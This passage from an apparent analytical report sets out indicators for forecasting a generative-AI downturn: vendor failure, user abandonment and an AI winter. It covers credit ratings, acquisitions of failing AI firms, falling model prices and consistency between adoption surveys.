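| Vendor failure | Share of OpenAI's costs that its revenue covers, about 43 percent | No improvement in a year, with fundraising below target | Above 80 percent without large cuts in research |
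| User abandonment | Spending by Anthropic's customers of a year's standing, about nine times the level a year earlier | Lower spending and lower use for two quarters | Continued growth after discounts end |
| User abandonment | American businesses using AI, 17 to 20 percent | A fall of three points that lasts a year | Above 25 percent |
| AI winter | Private AI investment, $344.7 billion in 2025 | A fall of half that lasts two years, with fewer research jobs and papers | Stable research despite lower investment |

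钛媒体 reported in *全球芯片股较峰值回撤近四成，AI泡沫破了吗？* (2026) that shares outside AI had reached new highs while chip shares fell. A general recession would pull down both, so if only AI shares fall, investors have probably changed their minds about AI.

Credit may give an earlier warning than share prices, since lenders gain little from a boom but can lose everything they lent. 钛媒体's *在座各位AI，都是“垃圾”* (2026) reports that the investment firm Blackstone had expected Anthropic to get an investment-grade credit rating by the end of 2026. By late October, Blackstone thought Anthropic might stay in the riskier BB category even after going public. A series of actual downgrades would be a much stronger sign than one firm's opinion.

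Counting only bankruptcies would miss many vendor failures. In the 914-company study, larger companies had absorbed about seven in ten of the AI companies that had closed or lost their independence. They had also absorbed all six developers of leading models that had closed or lost their independence by then. Some of these deals were profitable, while others were closer to rescues. In 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.ai's technology and hired its founder. Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection two years later. Forecasters should therefore check whether buyers paid more than investors had put in, and whether the product survived.

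Spending alone can be a misleading sign of user abandonment because the price of a given level of ability is falling so quickly. A customer who does twice as much work with a model that costs a fifth as much to use spends 60 percent less. That would hurt the developer's revenue even though the customer is relying on models more. Anyone watching for abandonment needs to know how much work customers do with the models, or at least how many tokens they use, as well as what they pay.

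A forecast also needs to use the same survey throughout. Stanford HAI reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and that 70 percent used generative AI in at least one part of their business. These figures are far above the Census Bureau's for all American businesses, so switching from Stanford HAI's survey to the Census Bureau's could make use appear to collapse. Stanford HAI's figure for agents is a more useful starting point. In nearly all business functions, fewer than 10 percent of organisations had deployed them, which leaves plenty of room for growth. If the figure is still that low in 2028, it would count against the hopes behind much of today's spending.

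A slump in generative AI would probably reach research last. The expert systems slump reached research years after it reached the market, so a forecaster who waited for the number of papers to fall could learn about a vendor failure long after it happened. Grant budgets and the number of new doctoral places might change sooner, because universities set them before the students write any papers.
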